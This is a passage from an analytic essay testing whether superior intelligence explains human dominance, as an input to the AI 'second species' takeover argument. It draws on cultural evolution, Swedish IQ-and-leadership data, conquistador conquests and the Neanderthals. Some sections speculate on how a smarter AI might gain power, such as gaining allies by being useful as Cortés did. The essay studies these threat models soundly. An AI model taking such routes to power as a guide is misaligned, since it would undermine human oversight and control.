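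Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn crusts of old termite nest at the entrance, watch for smoke from the other exits, seal those with dirt, and put their ears to the ground to hear where the animal moves. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. The hunters had inherited some of this method and improvised the rest, and it took several people who could talk to one another.

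In this account, reasoning, language and cooperation each make the others more valuable. A person who teaches someone to fish keeps the skill, unlike a person who gives away a fish. Language makes teaching easy. If an explanation takes the speaker one unit of effort and saves the listener a hundred, both come out ahead even if only one such favour in fifty is returned. This makes know-how excellent to trade, which gives people a reason to cooperate. Cooperation in turn makes language more useful, since there is little point in teaching an enemy. The more people share what they know, the more valuable it is to be good at learning and at finding things out.

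Some evidence fits this well. Pinker reports that hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32, long after they have finished growing. Hunting therefore seems to depend on knowledge that takes years to acquire. Across species, intelligence is also correlated with group living, meat-eating and long childhoods. But Pinker concedes that we cannot test statistically why only humans entered the niche, because they are too unusual.

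Inventing quickly gives people an advantage over tigers but not over bacteria, which can evolve resistance to a drug faster than chemists can bring out a new one. People would not have this advantage in speed over an opponent that could also invent things, and they have never had it in wars against one another.

If Pinker is right, the premise that humans prevail because of their superior cognitive ability is true but incomplete. In his account, reasoning was one of several abilities that developed together, and it would have been much less useful to a species that could not talk or cooperate. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a leading role, which many anthropologists think is a mistake.

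## Does human power come from individual intelligence or from accumulated culture?

The Yanomamö hunters improvised when they pushed a knotted vine down an armadillo burrow, but they had learned from other people how to recognise the burrow and smoke it. Many anthropologists think such inherited know-how explains far more of human success than improvisation does. They call it cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone.

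*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that although humans may be smarter than other animals, nobody is nearly smart enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in even one habitat. Over the last 60,000 years, humans have come to occupy a wider range than any other land species, and the paper disputes the usual explanation that large brains let people work out how to live almost anywhere. If the paper is right, most of a person's power comes from other people's minds, and a machine that surpassed one person's mind would not, just by doing so, surpass what made humans dominant.

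### What a clever newcomer can't work out

Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, contains cyanide. People make it safe by soaking and toasting it thoroughly. But small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, and nobody can taste them. A cook who tried a shorter method might therefore conclude that it worked just as well and saved hours. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes this example from Joseph Henrich and concludes that people sometimes have to keep up a useful practice even when their own reasoning leads them to doubt it.

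Trial and error fails here because a nearly correct method gives the cook no useful feedback. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, built the same difficulty into a computer game. Players designed a virtual arrowhead, and their success in simulated hunts depended on the design. They could change it by trial and error or copy another player's. In some versions, results improved gradually as a design got closer to the best one, so a player could reach it alone in small steps. In others, only designs very close to the best one did well, so a player whose design was slightly further off got no sign of being near it. Players got around this by copying someone who had already found the best design.

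Explorers have accidentally run a harsher version of this experiment. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The Yandruwandha people, who had long lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a local fern. After relations soured, the explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves, ate large amounts of it, grew weaker and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it probably removed most of the danger. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

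People don't always learn useful skills from others, even after long contact. Norse farmers settled Greenland in the Middle Ages and exchanged objects with Inuit hunters. According to *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, the Norse never adopted the harpoon, and the Inuit who acquired Norse chess pieces had no tradition of chess. A harpoon is of little use to someone who doesn't know where seals come up to breathe. The Norse settlements eventually died out and the Inuit stayed, although historians also blame a colder climate and declining trade.

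Knowledge from earlier generations also improves how people think. In the online forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a commenter who summarises Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* says that most people can learn maths but few would have invented Arabic numerals. The commenter also doubts that their physics degree would help them make bronze.

These cases are good evidence that a human brain alone is not enough for human success. But the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain as Burke, as well as local knowledge, so the cases are no evidence that people could have succeeded with less capable brains.

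### Does a small population forget?

*The origins of human cumulative culture* describes hunter-gatherer societies as having a "network memory", in which the group's knowledge is spread across individuals. If so, losing people should mean losing knowledge. In the 19th century an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit of north-western Greenland, and the survivors stopped making kayaks and bows. They took up both again some decades later, with no change in their brains, after migrants from Baffin Island showed them how.

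A simple model extends this to populations that never suffer a disaster. Suppose that N people all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most copies are worse than the original, and the most common result falls short of it by an amount α. Luck and experiment scatter the results, with a spread β, so a few people do better than their model. The average skill then changes in each generation by about

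β(ln N + 0.58) − α.

The logarithm appears because a larger group has a better chance of including someone exceptional, whom the next generation can copy. The skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.58). If α is five times β, the group needs about 83 people. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, it needs about 615. Small groups would therefore keep easy skills and lose hard ones, even if their members were as clever as people elsewhere.

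*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* adds that better technology feeds a larger population, which in turn sustains better technology. Two groups of equal ability could then settle into different stable states, one small with simple tools and the other large with advanced ones.

Tasmania is the best-known test of this idea. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland roughly 10,000 years ago and left a few thousand people without outside contact. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish but later gave up both. Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain its harder skills.

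His critics have several good replies. The model assumes that everyone can find and copy the best practitioner, but if children mostly learn from their parents and other relatives, the size of the whole population matters much less. The Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed, for instance because they had better food than fish. Wood and fibre rot, so the record of what they made is incomplete. Estimates of ancient populations are rough. Among recent hunter-gatherers, the harshness of the environment often predicts the complexity of tools better than population size does.

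Experimenters can vary group size directly. In some laboratory chains, volunteers pass on a skill such as tying knots, and they preserve it better when each learner can watch several people instead of one. Other experiments have found no benefit from larger groups. ASU News' *Being human* describes a computer-based version by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, which combined people with learning bots and which Derex called the first demonstration of cumulative cultural evolution in a laboratory. Such experiments can show that the mechanism is possible, but they are too short to be a good guide to what happens on an island over thousands of years. The Greenland case is more convincing than the Tasmanian one because the skills came back as soon as somebody could teach them.

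### Eighty-eight million years of evolution in 300,000

None of this measures how large an advantage culture gives. Perreault (2026) tried to do so in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* by estimating how long humans would have taken to spread as far as they have if they had adapted only through their genes, as a typical mammal does.

ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* describes how a researcher collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and combined them by genus, family and order, which are successively larger groups of related species. He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to its age, its number of species and the variation in their body mass. He used those relationships to estimate how much evolution a typical group would need before it covered as much land as humans do, about 51 million square miles.

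The estimate was roughly 88 million years. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that the group would have split into some 2,200 species, more than a third of the number in Perreault's data. Humans took about 300,000 years and remained one species, with less genetic diversity than some single populations of chimpanzees. The grey wolf, which has the next largest range, covers half as much land.

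Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups. He concluded that humans are generalists as a species but specialists as groups, each of which has perfected life in one kind of place. Kalahari hunter-gatherers might not survive long in Greenland, nor the Inuit in the Kalahari. In a separate comparison, *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* found that a mammal species' range is on average nearly 250 times larger than a language group's. Such small territories fit the cultural account, because people who could work out how to live anywhere would have less reason to specialise. But language groups may have small territories for other reasons, such as how quickly languages split.

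The figure of 88 million years is uncertain because it depends heavily on how steeply range rises with age. If range grew in proportion to age, a group would need ten times as long to cover ten times as much land, but if range grew with the square root of age, it would need 100 times as long. Other research suggests that the link between age and range is weak. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* examined 26,345 lineages and found that older ones do have larger ranges, but with a standardised effect of only 0.16. That result concerns single species, and groups of species may behave differently. Faurby and Antonelli (2018), in *Evolutionary and ecological success is decoupled in mammals*, studied subfamilies and found that their total range is strongly linked to traits that help animals colonise new places, such as large bodies and tolerance of many climates.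 Even an old group may cover little land because an ocean blocks its spread.

The 300,000-year figure is also open to question because it counts from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, whose ancestors already had culture. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports a comparison of stone tools from the last three million years with a baseline for how complex tools could get without toolmakers building on earlier generations' work. The earliest tools were simpler than the baseline, later ones roughly matched it, and by around 600,000 years ago tools exceeded it. Counting from then would halve Perreault's ratio to about 150, which is still very large.

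Change of any kind also tends to look faster over short periods. In an earlier paper, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) found this pattern in changes to both human technologies and the bodies of animals. After he corrected for it, and for the time between generations, culture still changed faster.

A bigger problem is that Perreault compared humans with other mammals, which doesn't separate the effects of culture from those of individual intelligence. His result is good evidence that people did not spread by genetic adaptation, but an animal that could reason out how to live in any new climate would also have spread without adapting genetically. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution and was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the cause could turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intellect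 or some combination. The manioc and nardoo examples are better evidence than any range map on whether culture or individual intelligence explains that success.

Range is also an imperfect measure of dominance. Wolves occupy more land than any other wild mammal, yet people have exterminated them across much of Europe and North America.

### The brain that culture needs

Chimpanzees have lived alongside humans for as long as humans have existed but have not accumulated anything like human culture. This suggests that culture itself depends on some unusual ability.

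Supporters of the cultural account mostly agree that individual intelligence matters. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives it a key role, because somebody has to come up with new variants and choose which ones to copy. On this account, fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any genius could invent. Even simple objects like the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions.

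Others give individual intelligence more credit. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* says that foragers need detailed knowledge of plants, animals and weather, but also depend on "improvisational intelligence", the ability to generate new knowledge by exploring, experimenting and drawing inferences. Psychologists who study tools make a similar case for technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will affect one another. A pupil who copied a bow-maker's strokes exactly would ruin most bows, because every piece of wood is different and the pupil has to work out where each one is too stiff.

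The two sides are probably right about different crafts. A bow maker can see at once when a stave bends badly, so understanding helps the maker correct it. Poorly prepared manioc poisons people too slowly for the cook to connect cause with effect, so copying faithfully is safer than reasoning. Most of what a society knows involves both understanding and copying.

Two animal experiments reported in 2024 undermine the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent alone. In one, researchers reported that bumblebees could learn from trained companions to open a two-step puzzle box, although bees left alone with the box did not solve it. The first step brought no reward, so a bee had no reason to attempt it. In the other, researchers reported that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia had learned from trained companions to get peanuts out of a machine by putting a ball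 in a drawer. None of the chimpanzees had discovered this during months with the machine.

The experiments don't show bees or chimpanzees accumulating culture, because people devised the solutions and taught them to the first animals. For culture to accumulate, the animals would have to keep adding improvements of their own. If an insect can copy a technique that it would never have found, this kind of copying can't be what lifted humans above other animals. The scarce ability must have been something else, such as inventing improvements, explaining them in words or remembering thousands of them. One commenter in the forum discussion claims instead that humans and chimpanzees differ only in imitation and that their individual intelligence is virtually the same.

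Some of that ability may itself result from culture. In the commenter's summary of Henrich, cooking and other food preparation allowed people to have smaller stomachs and larger brains, which in turn supported more culture. If toolmaking was already cumulative 600,000 years ago, this loop had time to shape the brains people have now. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood's theory that culture is now overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. Whether or not they are right, intelligence and culture are hard to treat as rival explanations if each helped produce the other.

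### What we have that lions lack

In his conversation with Gloor, Baumann argues that people's advantage over lions comes not only from intelligence but also from the billions of people, past and present, who built tools for them and passed on knowledge. In his view, lions were unlucky that nobody worked to make them more powerful. Gloor replies that a lion could not have used the tools. He thinks a sizeable threshold of intelligence separates humans from animals such as lions and chimpanzees, and that those above it can get all the benefits of culture.

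Gloor then asks whether there could be a world full of tools made for lions, in which lions made people miserable. Baumann says yes, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, though he means only that it is physically possible. Medieval armourers made plate armour that protected warhorses, but the riders still decided where the horses went. To gain control through armour, the horses would have had to make it themselves, or at least choose how to use it.

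Apes are a fairer test, since they have hands and learn well. Gloor says that even a society that did all it could to produce highly capable chimpanzees would not get them very far. The case of Kanzi, the ape in Bostrom's talk, supports this claim. Even with eager human teachers, he acquired a vocabulary that would be modest for a toddler. So there seems to be some kind of threshold, though it might depend on several traits, including language, patience and an interest in teaching, rather than on intelligence alone.

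Gloor's second claim is that tools amplify differences in ability. He says that a lion would eat Einstein but perhaps not an indigenous hunter who knew how to protect himself, because experience matters more than brilliance on the savanna. A superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably achieve nothing special, and might run out of electricity. But in a world full of tools and written knowledge, a small advantage in intelligence can make a large difference to what someone achieves. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, whose intellectual achievements were beyond an average brain.

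Tools can also reduce such differences. Gloor himself notes that the best poker players probably have a smaller edge over average players than they used to, because teaching sites and software have spread good play. But he argues that poker is a narrow game in which people have already made the easy discoveries, and that the wider world has more left to find. This seems right about scientific research but wrong about much of ordinary life, where a calculator, for example, lets nearly everyone do arithmetic that only a few people could once do.

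In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding rejects the contrast between intelligence and tools. He observes that a competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from a lion, because it would lack the tools to do so. Humans had upright walking, vocal cords and skilled hands as well as a brain that could acquire culture. He regards the brain itself as a collection of tools, with no "special intelligence thing" among them. He compares a person's IQ to a country's gross domestic product, a single informative number that sums up countless different things. On this view, the brain is necessary but not sufficient for almost everything people achieve.

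His point about hands and voices adds something, because an elephant has a larger brain than a human but uses tools for little more than scratching itself with branches. His point that abilities are themselves tools is mostly a choice of words. If everything that helps an animal reach its goals counts as a tool, then "humans win because of their tools" is true by definition. The interesting question is what happens when ability changes and everything outside the head stays the same, or the reverse. Baumann also suspects that his disagreement with Gloor is mostly semantic, and grants that intelligence correlates strongly with power today.

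### Alice, Bob and the premise that survives

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average man in 21st-century America who has more accumulated culture to draw on. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Grace attributes much of Bob's power to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate with far more people, because he has banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice had only an occasional gathering of several tribes.

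Grace makes the same point about a single project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. She argues that someone twice as clever as everybody else can only buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, not technology that is twice as good.

The comparison of Alice with Bob makes culture look decisive partly because it keeps ability within the human range. Alice is cleverer than Bob by some amount within that range, while Bob has tens of thousands of years more culture. A chimpanzee in Bob's house, with the same bank account and telephone, would be unable to order anything, so comparing it with Bob makes ability look decisive instead.

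Both results make sense if power is more like the product of ability and culture than their sum. We can explain why one field is larger than another by comparing their lengths and widths, even though no particular share of a field's area comes from its width. People today have far more power than people did 50,000 years ago, and since brains have changed little, nearly all of that difference comes from culture. People also have far more power than the apes that live among them, and much of that difference comes from ability.

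The forum discussion quotes a strong version of the first comparison from the writer David Chapman. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power grew only when technologies began to accumulate a few thousand years ago. Farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so people with modern brains spent most of their history without either. Chapman goes too far, because hunters had spread over most of the world before anyone farmed, and probably helped to wipe out many of its largest animals. But those hunters had weapons and methods passed down from earlier generations, so their success doesn't show what intelligence can do alone.

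The premise that humans prevail because of their superior cognitive ability is therefore only partly true. That ability was necessary, since no other species has built up a culture like the human one, and apes that people raise and teach do not go on to build one. But the ability of one human mind is not sufficient, as the deaths of Burke and Wills show. The best-supported version of the premise is that cognitive ability, together with hands, speech and a readiness to cooperate, allowed groups to accumulate culture, which then multiplied what each person could do.

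For the second species argument, this means that a machine's prospects would depend on how much of human culture it could use, as well as on its intelligence. An AI that matched a single human mind would have matched only one of the factors behind human power. An AI with full access to human culture might gain a great deal from being smarter, if Gloor is right that tools amplify differences in ability. We can't judge how much from the comparison with chimpanzees, because the gap in ability is so wide that chimpanzees hardly benefit from human culture at all.

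## Among humans, do the more intelligent end up in charge?

People in the same country have access to much the same tools and knowledge, so comparing them gives a better idea of how much extra ability helps someone who can already use a culture. If intelligence brought control by itself, the most intelligent people in a country would be running it. Psychologists and economists have studied this by comparing intelligence test scores with records of who leads, who holds office and who earns most.

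### What a correlation of 0.27 means

Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples from earlier research in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one does not help to predict the other, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Studies of managers or students include few people with low intelligence scores, which makes the correlation look smaller than it is in the whole population. Correcting for this raised the figure to 0.27.

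A correlation of 0.27 means that differences in intelligence account statistically for only about 7% of the variation in leadership (0.27 squared). If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random is also the better leader about 59% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

The same correlation has a larger effect at the top. Suppose a country gives its important posts to the 1% of citizens who are best at leading. Their average IQ would be about 111, on the usual scale where the population averages 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) is 15. Nearly a quarter of them would still be less intelligent than the average citizen. The most intelligent 1% of citizens would be about five times as likely as citizens overall to get a post, but only about 5% of them would get one.

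Judge and his colleagues also found that leadership correlates more strongly with how intelligent a person seems to others than with how the person scores on a written test. Seeming intelligent may help people to lead, or others may assume that leaders are intelligent.

### Swedish mayors and chief executives

Running a city or a large company is very different from leading a team. The best evidence on people in high positions comes from Sweden. For decades, its military tested nearly every man at about 18, before he had a career. The reasoning test gave a score from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle fifth and 9 for the top 4%. A psychologist then interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential on the same scale, looking for traits such as perseverance, initiative and calm under stress.

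In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched these scores to election records. The average man scored 5.1 for reasoning and 5.3 for leadership. The averages below are for 2011. The scores cover only men, but the earnings include women.

| Group | Reasoning | Leadership | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
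| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

In Sweden, politicians' reasoning scores rise with each level of office. Over six elections, mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the population and members of parliament about 0.84. Swedes therefore put fairly clever people in charge, but not the cleverest. Doctors score higher than the politicians who fund their hospitals, just as many experts score higher than their employers. Political scientists also reason better than politicians, but have much lower leadership scores.

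Family privilege, which could both raise politicians' scores and give them connections, explains only a minor part of their advantage in reasoning. Dal Bó and his co-authors compared elected politicians with their own brothers and sisters, and found a gap 70% as large as the gap with the general population. Reasoning itself may not have won the politicians their seats, because a clever sibling may also be more confident or more interested in public affairs. Swedish parties also decide the order of names on the ballot, and few candidates win a seat from low on the list. A clever candidate therefore needs party colleagues who trust him or her with a high place.

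Business leaders show a similar pattern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men for cognitive ability and 92% for the traits that the psychologists rated, and was taller than 74%. The combination of the three that best predicted who became a chief executive gave the psychologists' rating a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%, and counted an extra centimetre of height nearly as much as an extra IQ point.

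On that combination, the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of men. But for every man who ran a large company, more than 100 others with a better combination than that median worked in lower management. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability, because about 31% of these chief executives came from the lowest six of the nine score bands, which contain three-quarters of all men.

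Their figures imply that the sample included roughly 145 heads of large companies. A man in the top two bands had about one chance in 3,000 of being among them, compared with about one in 22,000 for a man in the lowest six. The abler men were thus more than seven times as likely to get such a job, but very few men at any level of ability did. This is partly because a country has far more clever people than large companies. But if boards had chosen by cognitive ability alone, all 145 would have been in the top band, and most were far below it.

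Some men got to the top in ways that no board controlled. Founders had the top job because they started the firm, and heirs often had it because their parents owned the firm. The founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower on cognitive ability than the heads of other companies.

### Are the highest earners the cleverest?

Money is a source of power too, and people with more of it tend to be more intelligent. The pattern is less clear among the very rich. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages and cognitive test scores of 59,000 men in Sweden. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

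Keuschnigg and his co-authors had expected something like this, because family background and early success can both lead to further success. Fortune (2023) quotes their conclusion that men with extraordinary wages are no more deserving than men who earn half as much. An announcement by the University of Amsterdam (2023) attributes much of the difference to luck and social background, but adds that the data covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills.

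The economist Marko Terviö soon tried the same analysis on Finnish conscripts. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), a preliminary draft, he found no levelling-off. Average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings range, and 29% of the top 1% of earners scored in the highest possible band. In the Swedish data, the share of men in that band fell steeply among the top 3% of earners. Terviö had no firm explanation for the difference. A later study of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, quoted in Cowen's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), also found that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper at the top. The Swedish plateau may therefore reflect something particular to Sweden or its records.

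The countries differ less than the titles of these papers suggest. Even in Finland, the top 1% of earners averaged only about the 80th percentile of the men who took the test, so about one in five of those men scored above that average.

### When followers can't or won't follow

Beyond some point, more intelligence might even handicap a leader. Fradera (2017) describes research by John Antonakis and colleagues on 379 mid-level leaders, with an average IQ of 111, at private companies in 30 countries, mostly in Europe. Colleagues' ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. One explanation is that people struggle to understand the plans of a leader much more intelligent than they are. The evidence is limited because only a minority of the leaders scored above 120, and because managers may still get good results even if their colleagues find them baffling. But the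 ratings still matter for leaders who depend on being understood and liked.

Subordinates also have their own interests. Adam Elkus emphasizes this in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). His main example is Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in secret with a few close associates. Informants told spies what they thought the spies wanted to hear, and the spies did the same with senior officers. Putin ended up badly wrong about whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus concludes that being intelligent doesn't make us any better at getting what we want from people.

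That goes too far, since the Swedish politicians had to win people over and were cleverer than average. A more able planner might also have guessed that his officials were flattering him and found someone willing to disagree. But the example does show that even a very clever ruler who relies on others for information can reason well from false reports and reach false conclusions. Putin's power came from his position, and he stayed in office after the plan failed.

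### A few hundred men and two empires

Individuals compete inside a system of laws and offices. When whole societies meet for the first time, they share no such system, and small groups have sometimes taken over far larger ones. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, used three conquests of the early 16th century as precedents for a takeover. In his view, they show that a few people with a moderate advantage can take control of a large society. (Modern humans also replaced the Neanderthals, but nobody wrote down how.)

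Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, which had several million subjects. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa ruled perhaps ten million people and had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Portugal had little more than a million people when Afonso de Albuquerque took three important Indian Ocean trading ports for it: Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men, and Hormuz in 1515.

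Historians have shown that these numbers are misleading. Spaniards were a small part of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Most of the attackers came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and from cities that resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. Cortés learned of these quarrels through his interpreter Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. In 1520 the Aztecs had driven him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then reached the capital and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor.

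In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the throne. Peoples the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards. Afonso also had local help at Goa, and he captured ports rather than the large inland states. Asians had lived with the same infections as Europeans for centuries, so disease gave him no comparable advantage and can't explain all three conquests.

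The invaders' own advantages were technology and experience. They had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, and in the Americas they had horses. The Spaniards had also spent more than 25 years subduing Caribbean islands, where they had learned to seize the local ruler first. The Aztecs and Incas had never fought anyone like them. Nothing suggests that the invaders were born cleverer, and Pizarro could not read. These cases therefore support the worry that a small group with better tools and more experience can take over without being more intelligent, but not the premise that superior cognitive ability brings control.

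The famous successes also make conquest look easier than it was. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with the same kinds of weapons Cortés had used, and four of them survived. Any estimate of how often a moderate advantage is enough has to include such expeditions too.

None of the three conquerors kept control of what he had taken. The Spanish crown removed Cortés as governor, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso, who heard the news shortly before he died. The kings were thousands of miles away, but the soldiers and officials there regarded royal orders as binding.

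### From people to machines

The weak correlations among people do not settle what would happen with a much more intelligent machine. Doctors, the highest scorers in the Swedish table, score only a little over one standard deviation above the average man, and people who worry about superintelligence have a far wider gap in mind. As with Alice and Bob, ability looks less important when we compare only humans than when we include chimpanzees.

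But we can't simply extend the human trend to larger gaps in intelligence either. Near the top of the human range, the advantage from extra ability grows among Finnish earners, disappears among Swedish earners, and becomes a disadvantage in European managers' ratings. These studies measure different things, and none includes anyone much smarter than the smartest humans.

The human evidence is more useful on how people come to power. Party members, company boards and kings gave people their positions and could often take them away. People of quite ordinary ability gain power through office, trust and coalitions. A very intelligent machine that had none of these would have to get them from somebody or find a way to gain power without them.

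A much smarter system might gain allies by being useful, as Cortés did. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join him, since he helped them defeat an enemy they had fought for generations, but they then lived under Spanish rule for 300 years.

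## Does what happened to other species tell us what AI would do to us?

People differ far less from one another in ability than they do from gorillas, so people who worry about a much smarter machine look to other species for precedents. But an AI would differ from those species because it would not have evolved in the wild, could learn from human writing, and would face opponents who had AI of their own.

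### Elephants, snakes and the first forests

Among animals other than humans, intelligence has little effect on which species prevails. Elephants are smarter than moths but do not control them, and sometimes the less intelligent species wins. Brown tree snakes reached Guam by ship soon after the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which were probably smarter than the snakes.

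Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a larger example in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. More than 350 million years ago, plants spread and diversified so fast that they changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died out, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and his co-authors conclude that superior intelligence does not decide such events.

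That is a good argument against a general law that smarter species displace less intelligent ones. It offers little reassurance about AI, because the animals died even though the plants had no aims.

Richards and colleagues also argue that AI depends on people, whereas rival species do not depend on each other. One species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its habitat. AI needs people to supply its electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep them alive. This would change if machines ran everything from the mines to the power stations, but Richards and colleagues think each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

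Being needed protects the weaker party only while the need lasts. American farmers depended on horses and mules, and kept about 26 million of them around 1915. By 1960, after the tractor and the lorry had spread, about 3 million were left, even though nobody had been hostile to the animals.

Losing control need not mean extinction, however. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually gained independence. But unlike gorillas, colonized people were as able as their rulers and could learn the rulers' methods and use them to get free.

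### The Neanderthals

The closest precedent is the disappearance of the Neanderthals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and had brains about as large as ours. Modern humans were settling in Europe by about 45,000 years ago. The last Neanderthals died out roughly 5,000 years later, for reasons researchers still disagree about.

Some researchers think modern humans had better minds, and could plan further ahead, speak more fluently or invent more. They point to the figurines, cave paintings and shells carried far from the sea that have been found at modern human sites. If they are right, the case supports the second species argument, and it is alarming because a mental difference too small to show in brain size was enough for modern humans to prevail.

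The evidence that modern humans had a decisive mental advantage over Neanderthals is weaker than it used to look. Neanderthals made glue by heating birch bark, hunted large animals and probably used pigments. Much of the most impressive modern human art dates from after Neanderthals had died out. Art and tools also show what people had learned, which is a poor guide to what they were able to learn. Modern humans reached the eastern Mediterranean more than 100,000 years ago, but any mental advantage they had did not keep them there, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards.

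Other researchers put more weight on population size. Neanderthal DNA suggests that they lived in small, scattered groups in which close relatives sometimes had children together. Such a population can die out from a slight disadvantage. If there were 10,000 Neanderthals and each generation was 5% smaller than the last, none would be left after about 180 generations, or 4,500 years. If modern humans kept arriving from a larger population in Africa, they could have replaced the Neanderthals without any advantage in ability.

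On this account, AI systems could displace people without being smarter than them, by multiplying faster and doing slightly better for long enough. But people are in a much stronger position than the Neanderthals were, because there are eight billion people and AI systems so far multiply only when somebody pays for more computers.

The two groups also had children together. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals disappeared by joining a larger population, though their contribution to it was small. People and machines cannot have children together. The nearest equivalent is the merger that Altman, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, calls probably our best-case scenario. He suggests that people could plug electrodes into their brains or become close friends with a chatbot. It is hard to see how friendship with a chatbot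 would leave people with any say over the future.

All of these explanations may be partly true. The case shows that one kind of human can replace another within a few thousand years, but we can't tell from it how much of that was due to intelligence.

### Would a machine want to take over?

Modern humans and Neanderthals both came from a long line of animals that competed for food, territory and mates. In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate past. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to.

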